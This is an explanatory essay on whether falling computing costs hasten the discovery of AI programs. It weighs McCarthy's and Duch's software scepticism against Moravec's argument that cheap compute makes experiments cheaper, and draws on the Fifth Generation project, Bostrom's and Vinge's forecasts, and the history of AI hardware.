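# Does cheap computing power speed up the discovery of AI software?

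## The sceptics' case: AI lacks ideas, not faster computers

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) have often started from computer hardware. The forecaster estimates how much calculation a human brain does, then extrapolates the falling price of computing to find the year in which a machine of that power becomes affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec made such forecasts from the 1970s on. An equally old objection is that somebody still has to find the right program, however fast the machine is. Those who object, called software sceptics here, think that AI lacks ideas or knowledge and that faster computers will not supply them.

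### Programs, training and compute

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning one set of data into another. A program is one or more algorithms written so that a machine can run them. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) describes everything from the abacus to the modern computer as a device that takes in an array of data, transforms it by some rule, and gives out a new array. Adding a column of figures fits that description, and so does recognising a face, although nobody can write down the rule for recognising faces as they can for addition.

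Training avoids part of that trouble. An early example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which John McCarthy described in *Artificial Intelligence* (1978), written for an encyclopedia. The program judged positions using adjustable numbers, such as the relative worth of a king and an ordinary piece. It went through books of master games and changed the numbers until it predicted as many of the masters' good moves as possible. Samuel wrote the adjustment procedure, but the final values came from the games. A neural network takes the same idea much further. It has layers of simple units that each multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), add up the products and pass on a result. Training adjusts the weights over a great many examples to reduce errors.

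An AI experiment usually tests a new program, network design or training method. The researcher measures how well it does on a task and uses the result to decide what to try next. Each test, or trial, uses some amount of calculation, called compute.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared computers with nervous systems using MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step of the machine. By Moravec's count, a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in an image. The human retina makes a million such detections about ten times a second, so a computer needs a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS. Most of the uncertainty comes from that last step,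 which assumes that the retina is typical of the rest of the brain.

AI developers now measure computation mostly in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. They measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A 1 MIPS machine, which runs a million instructions per second, would need about three trillion years to do that many operations at one per instruction.

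Nordhaus estimates that computer performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since the days of hand calculation, depending on the standard used. Nearly all of that gain came after about 1940. An earlier version of the same work, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), found average growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, which compounds to a factor of roughly 400 billion. Moravec plotted computer power against cost and estimated that the doubling time fell from two years in the 1950s to one year by the late 1990s. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling quickly, but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

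Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023 for the chips that now do most AI work, doubling every 1.7 years. The gain came in spurts, and Epoch AI puts the plausible range at 36% to 66% a year. A dollar spent on NVIDIA's GB300 chip buys about 37 times the performance that a dollar spent on NVIDIA's P100 bought in 2016.

Falling chip prices explain only part of the growth in the compute that AI developers use. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, far faster than chips got cheaper, because developers also bought many more chips and ran them for longer. Evidence from developers who spent more on compute may therefore not show the effect of cheaper compute.

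### What the objection claims

Set out as premises, the sceptics' argument is short.

1. A computer does only what its program specifies.
2. Nobody knows a program for general intelligence.
3. A faster computer runs the same program sooner, so speed does not supply the missing one.

If all three hold, forecasters cannot use falling hardware prices to predict when AI will arrive. McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and so nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come.

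Samuel chose which numbers his checkers program could adjust, and the program learned their values. No quantity of master games would have turned it into a chess player. McCarthy makes the general point that programs can learn only the facts or behaviours that their formalisms can represent. Learning programs therefore weaken premise 1 without refuting it. They weaken it more when the formalism can represent more, because the designer has then specified less.

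Premise 3 has a known exception in game playing, where a program that looks further ahead often plays better. In 1977 a chess program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota open tournament and earned a master's rating. McCarthy discounted the achievement in his encyclopedia article because the program ran on an extremely fast computer and examined hundreds of thousands of positions for each move. He thought champion-level play without excessive computation would take new ideas. Thirty years later he had generalized this into a rule that whenever a computer needs a great deal of calculation to equal a person, its designers do not understand the mechanism the task requires.

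That is a fair standard for a science of intelligence. It is weaker as an objection to Moravec's forecasts, because he was predicting what machines would be able to do, and a program can win at chess even if it wastes computation. The two men disagreed partly because they wanted different things from the field.

### McCarthy's comments of 1976

McCarthy invented the programming language LISP and was Moravec's adviser at Stanford. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls him teaching that existing computers were sufficient and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs or, as he joked, "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In May 1976 Moravec circulated a draft that put the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of a million. McCarthy replied with a note of about a page, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976).

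McCarthy saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that the computers of the time, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase Moravec wanted, a point that accounts of their dispute tend to omit.

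A draft of *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) said, in effect, that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and only the machinery was lacking. This claim comes close to denying premise 2. In the sharpest of the criticisms, McCarthy called it "simply false" and offered a test to support his judgment.

The test used Moravec's own arithmetic. One simple operation, such as sharpening a picture by subtracting the local average, would take the laboratory's PDP-10 computer 160 seconds on an image of a million points. The draft described human vision as applying about a thousand layers of such operations, so fully processing one picture would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy thought even that was too high, because a program would not need to apply every operation to every part of the image. A newer model of the machine would cut the time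 to 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours. Moravec had already used several times 44 hours of computer time. If he knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could run it slowly on one picture and show everyone the result.

The sceptics' argument is hard to answer if the claim is that solutions are already known, because an existing program can be shown to work at any speed, given patience and enough memory. It has much less force against the weaker claim that solutions exist but have yet to be found. Anyone developing a vision program has to test it on many pictures, change something, and test it again. At 44 hours per picture, a PDP-10 doing nothing else can process fewer than 200 pictures in a year.

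McCarthy's view barely changed in the following decades. In *Comments on "The State of Technology in Artificial Intelligence"* (1977), he complained that AI was 95% experimental and 5% theoretical, and that the theoretical share ought to be about 20%. He thought researchers could still learn from experiments in chess, theorem proving and learning, and he blamed the shallowness of much current work on sponsors who expected three breakthroughs a year from every project. But someone who thought the field had too many experiments for its theory would see little benefit in making experiments cheaper. In 2007 he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". According to Moravec, the machines that AI researchers used in those days ran at about 1 MIPS. The two men's estimates of the hardware that human-level AI requires differed by a factor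 of about a hundred million.

### Duch and the fifth-generation project

*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) collects readers' comments on an article by Moravec, published in an online journal, about when hardware would match the brain. Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at the Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, was surprised by so much emphasis on speed. He cited a case in which a government had funded the development of faster computing and succeeded in getting it.

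Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. Its announced aim, the Los Angeles Times (1989) recalled, was a machine that would think, talk and respond to voice commands. The engineers built computers specialised for logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine derives what follows. They measured speed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is a single step, such as deriving "this is a mammal" from "all whales are mammals" and "this is a whale". Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, records a plan for a machine doing 30,000 inferences per second in December 1983. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) confirmed that the project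 had reached its target of 100 million by 1992. That was more than three thousand times the speed of the first planned machine, but the project had not produced a computer that could think and talk.

McCarthy (1983) predicted this outcome in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, a review of a book that presented the project as a challenge to America. He had little doubt that the parallel machines would work, since building them was straightforward engineering, but he thought common sense required discoveries "that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited the project's institute and asked who was working on common sense, he learned that no one was.

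The Fifth Generation project is a less clear-cut example than Duch made it. Bibel, a sympathiser, judged it an outstanding scientific success but put its economic impact at "probably close to zero". Feigenbaum later attributed the Japanese manufacturers' disenchantment to a lack of useful applications and to the choice of Prolog, a programming language outside the mainstream. A New York Times story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the computer industry had moved in another direction while the project kept to its plan. Some of the disappointment was therefore commercial. The machines were also designed to be fast at one thing, logical inference, so the project had settled on its theory of intelligence before it built them. The outcome is good evidence that a fast computer with the wrong program achieves little, but much weaker evidence about what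 happens when researchers with many different theories all get fast general-purpose machines.

Duch's own position was moderate. He wrote that speed was "just one necessary condition" and that the proper structure of intelligent machines was the other. Moravec answered the same day that scale mattered much more than most AI researchers had thought. A human brain is only about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, whereas he estimated that AI researchers had been working with a hundred-million-fold shortage of computer power. On this argument, if a thousandfold shortage is enough to keep a mouse from human thought, we can conclude little from the failures of programs with a far larger shortage.

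This answer rebuts anyone who takes the failures of early AI as proof that its ideas were bad, because by Moravec's numbers even good ideas would have failed. It does not answer Duch's main point, that the computers lacked organisation. The example of a mouse brain being too small shows that size is necessary, which Duch had granted, but a mouse already has a working, organised mammalian brain.

### Concepts, knowledge or structure

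McCarthy and Duch were both sceptics, but they thought AI was missing different things, and what cheaper compute could do about each one differs.

McCarthy's main complaint was that AI was missing concepts. In ordinary logic, for instance, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. People, however, often withdraw conclusions when they learn something new. They assume that a bird can fly, then drop the assumption when they learn it is a penguin. Starting in the 1970s, logicians and AI researchers developed formal systems that allow this kind of reasoning. That work needed paper and a lot of thought, and a computer a million times faster would not obviously have sped it up.

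A lack of knowledge is a separate problem. In his encyclopedia article, McCarthy wrote that reading a whole dictionary into a computer is easy, but that programs still failed to understand English because nobody had found a general enough way to give them the necessary background. His later example was MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing bacterial infections of the blood. Within its limits it did better than practising doctors, but it contained information only about bacteria, symptoms and treatments, and none about patients, hospitals, death or events in time. Robin Hanson, an economist who also commented on Moravec's article, noted that many researchers had deliberately chosen fields they thought were short of knowledge rather than processing power. Faster machines save little labour if people must type in the facts by hand, as the Cyc project set out to do with common sense, but compute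 might matter a great deal if a program could learn them by reading. McCarthy expected machines that learn like children to work eventually, but in 2007 he thought programs did not yet understand language well enough to learn much from text.

In Duch's version of the argument, researchers don't know how to arrange the parts of an intelligent machine, even if they have the parts. For chess the arrangement was fairly simple, a search through possible moves guided by rules of thumb. Go was harder, and everyday thinking harder still. Researchers who hoped to copy the brain faced a similar problem, because they could simulate a few neurons accurately or many neurons crudely, and much of the wiring was unknown. A faster computer can simulate more neurons accurately. It does not reveal how they are wired, although it lets researchers test more guesses.

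That last possibility is the weak point in premise 3. Researchers write programs partly by trial and error, and a slow or expensive computer limits how many things they can try. Would cheap compute help them find the missing concepts, knowledge or structure sooner, and if so, how long after the hardware became affordable would the right program follow?

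## The reply: faster computers make experiments cheap

Moravec had already given his answer in the 1976 draft that McCarthy criticised, just below the claim that brute-force solutions were known. He wrote that with more processing power, competing schemes that were too slow for existing machines "could be compared by experiment", and the outcomes would often suggest improvements. Nobody would need to know the right program in advance. The experimentation reply, as this report calls it, is that researchers who can do more experiments will find the right programs soon after hardware can run them.

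### The essay of 1976

Moravec said that AI researchers spent their effort looking for solutions that needed little computing, even where they had no evidence that such solutions existed. He called this honourable science but a slow way to get the job done. He wanted researchers to get inefficient programs working first and improve them afterwards, with computers doing part of the work. Optimising compilers, which use computer time to turn a programmer's text into fast machine instructions, would save people from writing those instructions by hand. MACSYMA, an MIT system that did algebra and calculus, would speed up theoretical work. Researchers would then use each crude result to build a better one.

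The essay compares this with powered flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible. Flying with a weak engine is extremely hard, but Moravec wrote that with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers could best refine their understanding of lift and turbulence after some experience with mediocre aeroplanes, and within a few decades their aircraft far surpassed birds.

The history of flight supports the point about experience more than the one about power. In 1903 Samuel Langley's piloted aircraft fell into the Potomac River, although its engine was much more powerful than the one the Wright brothers flew with that December. The Wrights had tested wing shapes in a small wind tunnel, where each trial cost very little, and these tests seem to have helped them more than engine power did.

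Moravec blamed the field's neglect of engineering partly on snobbery. He thought many of its leading figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, so that once someone found the laws of intelligence, building an intelligent machine would be trivial. He wondered where space travel would be if Goddard and von Braun had looked for the universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets. McCarthy, by contrast, wanted more theory.

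Moravec applied the same advice to his own design for a computer made of very many processors, which takes up much of the draft. He expected even a careful design to look naive once people had used a working version. He thought simulating the machine on an ordinary computer would be "next to useless", because the simulation would run so slowly that he could try only a few trivial programs, which are unrepresentative. He preferred to build a moderate-sized version and learn from its mistakes. This is a good argument for experiments, but it also implies that an experiment may have to be fairly large before anyone can learn from it.

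Moravec changed little in the text after McCarthy's criticism. *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977), which merged two earlier essays, repeated the passage about comparing schemes and the sentence McCarthy had called false, about known brute-force solutions. Moravec did make one phrase more cautious. In the 1976 draft he expected people to match natural intelligence "in short order", but in the 1977 version he expected them to take about as long as other technological achievements had taken.

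### A vision program for a robot cart

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec added an example from his own research, a program he was writing to drive a vehicle through cluttered terrain using a television camera. The program tracked objects from one image to the next and judged their distance from parallax, the apparent shift of an object when the camera moves. Although he had written it efficiently, it needed several minutes of computing for each image. He often had to run it on tens of images to tell whether a change had helped, which took hours. He could not reasonably try many promising ideas because they would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, making a typical run last days or weeks.

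If "several minutes" means five and "tens of images" means thirty, a test takes two and a half hours. The table shows what happens on a machine 1,000 times faster, which Moravec expected to be available for the same price within ten years. The last column assumes that a researcher also spends two hours thinking up and programming each change, and needs the result of one change before starting the next.

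| Program under test | Test on the original machine | Test on a machine 1,000 times faster | Increase in changes tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existing program | 2.5 hours | 9 seconds | 2.2 times |
| An idea 10 times slower | 25 hours | 90 seconds | 13 times |
| An idea 100 times slower | about 10 days | 15 minutes | 112 times |

For the program Moravec already had, a thousandfold speedup only a little more than doubles the rate of work, because the researcher still needs two hours. The speedup helps almost entirely with ideas that need much more computing. Even an infinitely fast computer would raise the bottom figure only from 112 to 126, so a further thousandfold speedup would add little unless researchers moved on to ideas that needed more computing still.

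### Better performance, less optimising, more trials

Faster computers help AI in at least three ways, which Moravec's essays run together.

A faster computer may simply make a given program perform better. The Northwestern chess program of 1977 ran on a computer about 20 times as fast as those that earlier chess programs had used. Similarly, Moravec wanted the cart to take pictures more often than once every two feet, which he thought was almost certain to help. This required very little new programming, and he lacked only the computer time.

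Faster computers also let programmers stop worrying about speed. Programs in interpreted Lisp, a language the computer translates as it runs, were much easier to write than programs in machine instructions, but Moravec estimated that they needed 10 to 100 times as much computing. By his figures, someone using an interpreter on a PDP-10 that many people shared might get a thousandth of the machine's full power.

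By the 1990s, computers were taking over some of the tuning as well. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, observed that at 1 MIPS the best vision programs were carefully tuned by hand. At 100 MIPS, programs could compare their input with so many hypotheses, using so many adjustable numbers, that learning programs set those numbers better than overworked programmers did. Similarly, the good programs for reading printed text in the late 1980s, running at about 10 MIPS, relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. When computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

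Lastly, researchers can try more candidate programs, and the experimentation reply is, strictly speaking, only about this effect. A sceptic who thinks the right program is missing can accept that a known program plays better chess on a faster machine. Saving programmers' time helps somewhat, since they may use it to look for new ideas, but they still have to find those ideas.

One way to tell the effects apart is to run the new program on the old computer. If it works there, however slowly, the new computer wasn't needed to run it and can only have helped people find it. If the old program does as well as the new one on the new computer, the improvement didn't require a discovery.

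Moravec's 1998 paper contains such a case. He estimated that finding three-dimensional objects in clutter, such as parts jumbled in a bin, takes 10,000 MIPS at a practical speed. Researchers had already demonstrated it at 10 MIPS, in runs of about an hour. McCarthy had asked for such a slow demonstration in 1976. The lag was negative because the software came before the hardware that would make it useful. The example supports Moravec's argument, because the program was ready when faster machines came. But it also shows that researchers can make discoveries on computers a thousand times too slow for practical use, as long as a run ends within hours. For much more elaborate vision experiments, he thought that computer memories were too small and "research careers are too short".

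Recent retellings of Moravec's 1976 essay pay less attention to the distinction between compute improving a system's performance and compute letting researchers try more ideas. *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) revived the essay under the name "the Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie, who works on evaluating AI systems, had earlier spent months at Oxford designing specialised neural networks for computer vision, but in early 2021 a simple system trained with far more compute did better. That example is about performance, as is most of Albanie's reading of Moravec, which mentions only in passing what computing power lets researchers try. A blog post in response, *The compute theory of everything* (2026), objects that compute is necessary but not sufficient, because large language models have a limited design. The objection has some force against the idea that larger machines will do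 everything with today's methods, but less against the experimentation reply, whose supporters would expect cheap compute to help researchers find a better design.

### The premises of the reply

The experimentation reply needs four premises.

1. Trial and error can reach the right program.
2. Trials consist mainly of computation.
3. Trials that researchers can afford show what works at full scale.
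4. Researchers get the faster machines, and are not themselves the limit.

The conclusion is that the lag between affordable hardware and working software is short.

Each premise can fail separately. If trial and error cannot find the program, running more trials will not help. A trial may also depend on something that faster computers do not speed up, such as a robot driving across a room or a person typing in facts. In 1998 Hanson asked Moravec whether hardware would still set the pace of progress when the work was to acquire terabytes of knowledge. Moravec replied in general terms that computer power was the "pacing factor" under the circumstances at the time. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received an enormous computer overnight.

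The premise about scale matters most for timing. If small, cheap tests are a reliable guide to full-sized runs, researchers can do most of their searching before they can afford full-sized machines. Otherwise, they can't properly begin the search until they can pay for full-sized runs. As for the last premise, falling prices don't help researchers whose budgets fall equally fast, and in the cart example the programmer's two hours soon matter more than the computer's nine seconds.

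In the 1978 essay, Moravec expected hardware equivalent to a human brain in about ten years. He supposed that software would keep pace, because "big computers are great programming aids". That implies no lag between hardware and software, and thinking machines by the late 1980s. Their failure to appear by then is poor evidence about the lag, because by Moravec's later account AI researchers were still working with about 1 MIPS in the late 1980s.

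### How many trials did evolution need?

In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec said he assumed that a feasible amount of engineering trial and error would be enough to produce intelligence. He reasoned that evolution had produced natural intelligence in a limited number of survival experiments, "no more than about 10^18", and that engineers had already made much of the same progress. Each experiment is presumably the life of one animal, which tests whether it leaves descendants.

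Moravec did not say where his figure of 10^18 lives came from. His 1978 essay dates the first neurons to about a billion years ago. At one generation a year, 10^18 lives would mean an average of a billion animals in each generation. That is plausible for the single line of species that led to humans, but far too low for all animals with nervous systems, since ants alone number far more than a billion. Moravec said his figure included all the failures, but counting only the human line leaves out every other lineage that evolved for just as long and never reached human intelligence.

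Even 10^18 trials would take far too long to repeat on a computer. Moravec rated a housefly's nervous system at roughly 100 MIPS, so simulating a month of a fly's life would take about 2.6 × 10^14 instructions, and 10^18 such lives would take 2.6 × 10^32. A computer of 100 million MIPS, his estimate for a human brain, would need about 80 billion years, without counting the work of simulating the flies' environment. The argument therefore depends on engineers needing far fewer trials than evolution did.

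There are good reasons to think people search for designs more efficiently than evolution does. They can often predict what will happen in a simple situation without testing it, and they can combine successes from separate lines of work. Moravec told Hanson that information technology was retracing the evolution of nervous systems about 10 million times as fast as the original. But he seems to have based that ratio on growth in size, since the largest nervous systems doubled in mass about every 15 million years, while computers doubled in power every year or two. If so, the ratio shows that engineers have built more powerful machines quickly, but it is little evidence of how much of the software they have found, which is what the sceptics dispute.

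The essays of the 1970s explain more convincingly how a search can be short. The number of trials needed to find the best arrangement of many parts in one go grows exponentially with the number of parts. With 20 parts and 10 options for each, there are 10^20 arrangements, more than all of Moravec's survival experiments. A designer who builds in stages needs far fewer trials. If the 20 parts are split into five groups of four, each group has 10,000 arrangements, making 50,000 in all. Moravec adds a term for overall planning that grows exponentially with the number of stages, say 10^5 here, which brings the total to 150,000. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design. Evolution also worked in stages, building proteins from amino acids, cells from proteins and animals from cells.

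Working in stages saves trials only if the designer can tell a good part from a bad one before the whole system is finished. Evolution had such a test, because each of our ancestors had to survive with the brain it had. AI researchers also have one for some problems. A program that detects edges is useful before anyone can write one that recognises objects, and its errors are easy to count. In the 1970s, nobody had a comparable way to measure partial progress in common sense. In 1998, Moravec hoped that a commercial robot industry would provide one, since customers would pay for each small improvement.

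Another weakness is that anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, so our existence can't tell us whether evolution succeeds on most planets or on one in a trillion. Moravec's examples of separate evolution partly answer this. The common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves, yet octopuses learn quickly. In a film he cites, one pulled the cork from a fishbowl to reach a lobster. Crows became highly intelligent with brain regions that mammals lack. If clever animals evolved several times from such simple beginnings, their cleverness was probably not a fluke. But Moravec acknowledged that technological culture has appeared in only one species.

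The evolution argument gives good support to the claim that undirected trials can produce intelligence, and so to a weak form of the first premise. But a short lag requires that people can produce intelligence within decades, with the number of trials they can run. Moravec offered little support for that beyond his confidence in engineers.

### Copying the answer from the brain

A forecaster who doubts that researchers will find the program by searching can hope that they will learn it by studying the brain. The philosopher Bostrom (1998) made this case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, first written in 1997. He argued that a brain-like machine needs sufficient hardware, sensory input, the right learning rules and a suitable initial structure. Cameras and microphones could already supply the input. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that neuroscientists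 were not far from knowing them.

The initial structure was the hard part, but Bostrom cited experiments suggesting that there might not be much of it to discover. When researchers redirected visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and even across species. If experience shapes most of the detailed circuits, researchers need to copy only a general design. In 1998, Moravec made the related point that a genome of a few billion bits has to guide the development of a brain of 100 billion neurons.

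Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough to make the software possible in about fifteen years, by 2012. He estimated that the hardware would need to perform between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024, though AI researchers might wait up to another decade for machines that fast. The software would therefore come four to eight years after supercomputers were fast enough if the lower figure is right, but before then if the higher one is.

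Cheap compute has a smaller role in Bostrom's account than in Moravec's. Bostrom expected faster computers to help neuroscientists run simulations, but he listed them alongside better electrodes, scanners, more selective drugs and chips connected to living neurons. Faster computers would not shorten an experiment that has to wait for a ferret to grow. Bostrom thus relied less than Moravec on finding the program by trial and error, and he dropped the assumption that trials are mainly computation. His lag depends on the pace of neuroscience, which depends only partly on the price of computers.

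In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a later reply to critics, Bostrom accepted that software seemed a harder problem than hardware. One critic, Jerry Ravetz, doubted that machines would keep getting smarter, given how badly information technology malfunctions. Bostrom understood him to mean that software on faster computers becomes so bulky and full of errors that it cancels out the gains. He thought this applied at most to traditional AI, because brains work reliably with unreliable parts and programs modelled on brains could do the same.

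Bostrom also checked his predictions in postscripts to the original paper. In October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which exceeded the lower requirement, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In March 2008 there was still none, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. By the end of 2012, nobody had built a human-level machine from the principles of the brain.

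Bostrom's judgment of backpropagation bears on the premise about scale. Engineers in 1997 usually trained neural networks by this method, which traces an error at the output back through the network to work out how to change each weight. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well, and he looked to biology for something better. The large language models of the 2020s are enormously bigger, and engineers train them by backpropagation, so experience with small networks had been a poor guide to what large ones could do.

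### How long a search would take

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, accepted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that researchers would find the software by experiment, but drew a less optimistic conclusion. He thought the process would probably involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", in which case thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He did not estimate how many years this would take, but said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

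Moravec and Vinge could both be right about the method and still disagree about the date, because the lag depends on how many trials the search takes. In a simple model that Moravec sent to Hanson in 1998, researchers succeed in the same year that their computers reach 100 million MIPS, so the lag is zero by assumption. Hanson replied that a complete model would have to state how many trials are needed, what each one costs, and how the number of trials varies with the number of researchers, none of which Moravec had supplied.

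As a rough calculation, suppose a laboratory with a fixed yearly budget can pay for one full-scale trial in the year the hardware first becomes affordable, and the price of computing then halves every year, as in Moravec's model. The laboratory can run one trial in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, for a total of 2^n − 1 trials after n years. A thousand trials take ten years, and a million take only twenty. In the tenth year the budget buys 512 times as much computing as in the first, which agrees with Vinge's expectation of hardware well beyond the brain's. If prices fall more slowly, at the rate Epoch AI reports for recent chips, a thousand trials take about fifteen years. At Moravec's rate, a hundred laboratories that never repeat one another's work could run a thousand trials in less than four years.

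A forecaster can be wrong about the number of trials by a factor of a thousand and miss the date by only ten years. This is the best reason to expect a fairly short lag, but it holds only while computing prices keep falling and researchers can think of a thousand designs worth testing.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) considered two extreme cases for the last of these conditions. He assumed that V = exp(W), where W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed of computers, so each addition to knowledge multiplies speed. If a constant number of people work without help from computers, knowledge grows steadily, dW/dt = 1, and speed grows exponentially. If computers do all the work, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, dW/dt = exp(W). Starting from W = 0, this gives V = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

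Faster computers do nothing to speed up discovery in the first of these cases, while in the second the pace of discovery depends only on computer speed. The experimentation reply describes an intermediate case, in which people think of the candidates and computers test them. The effect of cheaper computing on the pace of discovery then depends on how much of the work each does.

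## Whether early AI advanced in step with its computers

If faster computers help researchers find the right programs by letting them run more trials, AI progress should have slowed whenever its computers stopped getting faster. Moravec argued in 1998 that this had happened for most of the field's history. In his view, AI programs improve at about the same rate as the computers researchers use, and those computers hardly got faster between 1960 and 1990.

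### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec estimated that general computer power grew 100,000-fold over those thirty years. The power available to a single AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS, because the computers that AI researchers could afford fell in price about as fast as computing did. The table lists the machines he named. The price for the 1970s comes from *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), which summarizes his book's third chapter.

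| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | comparable to a 1990s supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | about $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
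| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The first AI centres had the largest computers of their day, partly because the US government hoped for programs that would translate Russian. The government was disappointed by the early results, though the launch of Sputnik kept some funding in place. Military support then fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam war, and laboratories kept using ageing equipment. Stanford got a 1.5 MIPS machine in the late 1970s, but only as a gift from the manufacturer. Funding recovered a little in the 1980s, but more groups shared it by then. Moravec also blamed habit and a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been fast enough.

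After 1990, researchers had no reason to buy slower or cheaper computers, so falling prices finally gave them more computing power. Moravec wrote that the power available to a program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs for reading, speech and driving improved over the same years.

Reading programs relied increasingly on learning, until by 1998, according to Moravec, the best ones learned their entire data sets. Handwriting recognisers followed a similar path, including those the Post Office used to sort mail. In speech recognition, Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II in 1992. It could recognise several thousand words from any English speaker, and it ran on a 15 MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. A learning procedure set its word detectors using hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers,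 so Sphinx II needed a large collection of recordings as well as faster computers.

One of Moravec's examples is EQP, a theorem-proving program that in 1996 proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The run took five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

This history supports the experimentation reply less than it seems to. In the 1970s many people shared each PDP-10, whereas by the mid-1980s individual researchers had their own workstations and there were far more machines. AI researchers as a group could therefore run many more trials in 1988 than in 1975, although each trial could be no larger. If the field really did stall until 1990, then the extra trials did little good, and researchers had lacked the ability to run larger ones.

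Moravec gave figures for the computers used between 1960 and 1990, but only a general impression of how much AI programs improved. MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections better than practising doctors, dates from the 1970s, in the middle of the period when AI had supposedly stalled.

Chess gave Moravec something closer to a comparison group. Computer companies wanted the publicity of a winning program, so they lent chess programmers their best machines throughout these decades. Ratings rose steadily from about 800 in 1956 to more than 2700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec gave some credit to a few good ideas that programmers found by trial and error, but more to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. The contrast between chess and the rest of AI is better evidence than the revival of the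 1990s, because the two groups worked at the same time with different hardware. However, faster computers improve chess programs directly by letting them look further ahead, even if nobody discovers better software.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI advanced. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the largest machine that any AI researcher could use, Moravec needed to show that this machine had also stayed near 1 MIPS. Hanson thought that before 1990 some researchers had used Connection Machines, which had thousands of small processors.

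Moravec answered that AI researchers could never have afforded a supercomputer, even if they had pooled their budgets for decades. He had tried the Connection Machine during a sabbatical at its manufacturer in 1992. He attempted in half a dozen ways to fit one of his robot programs, which built a map from sensor readings, onto a model with 4,096 processors. The program repeatedly had to line up two grids of data, and the processors were slow to communicate. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it. Two ordinary workstations like the one on his desk, at 20 MIPS each, would have done the same job for much less money. He said that other users had the same experience and that AI laboratories made very little use of their Connection Machines.

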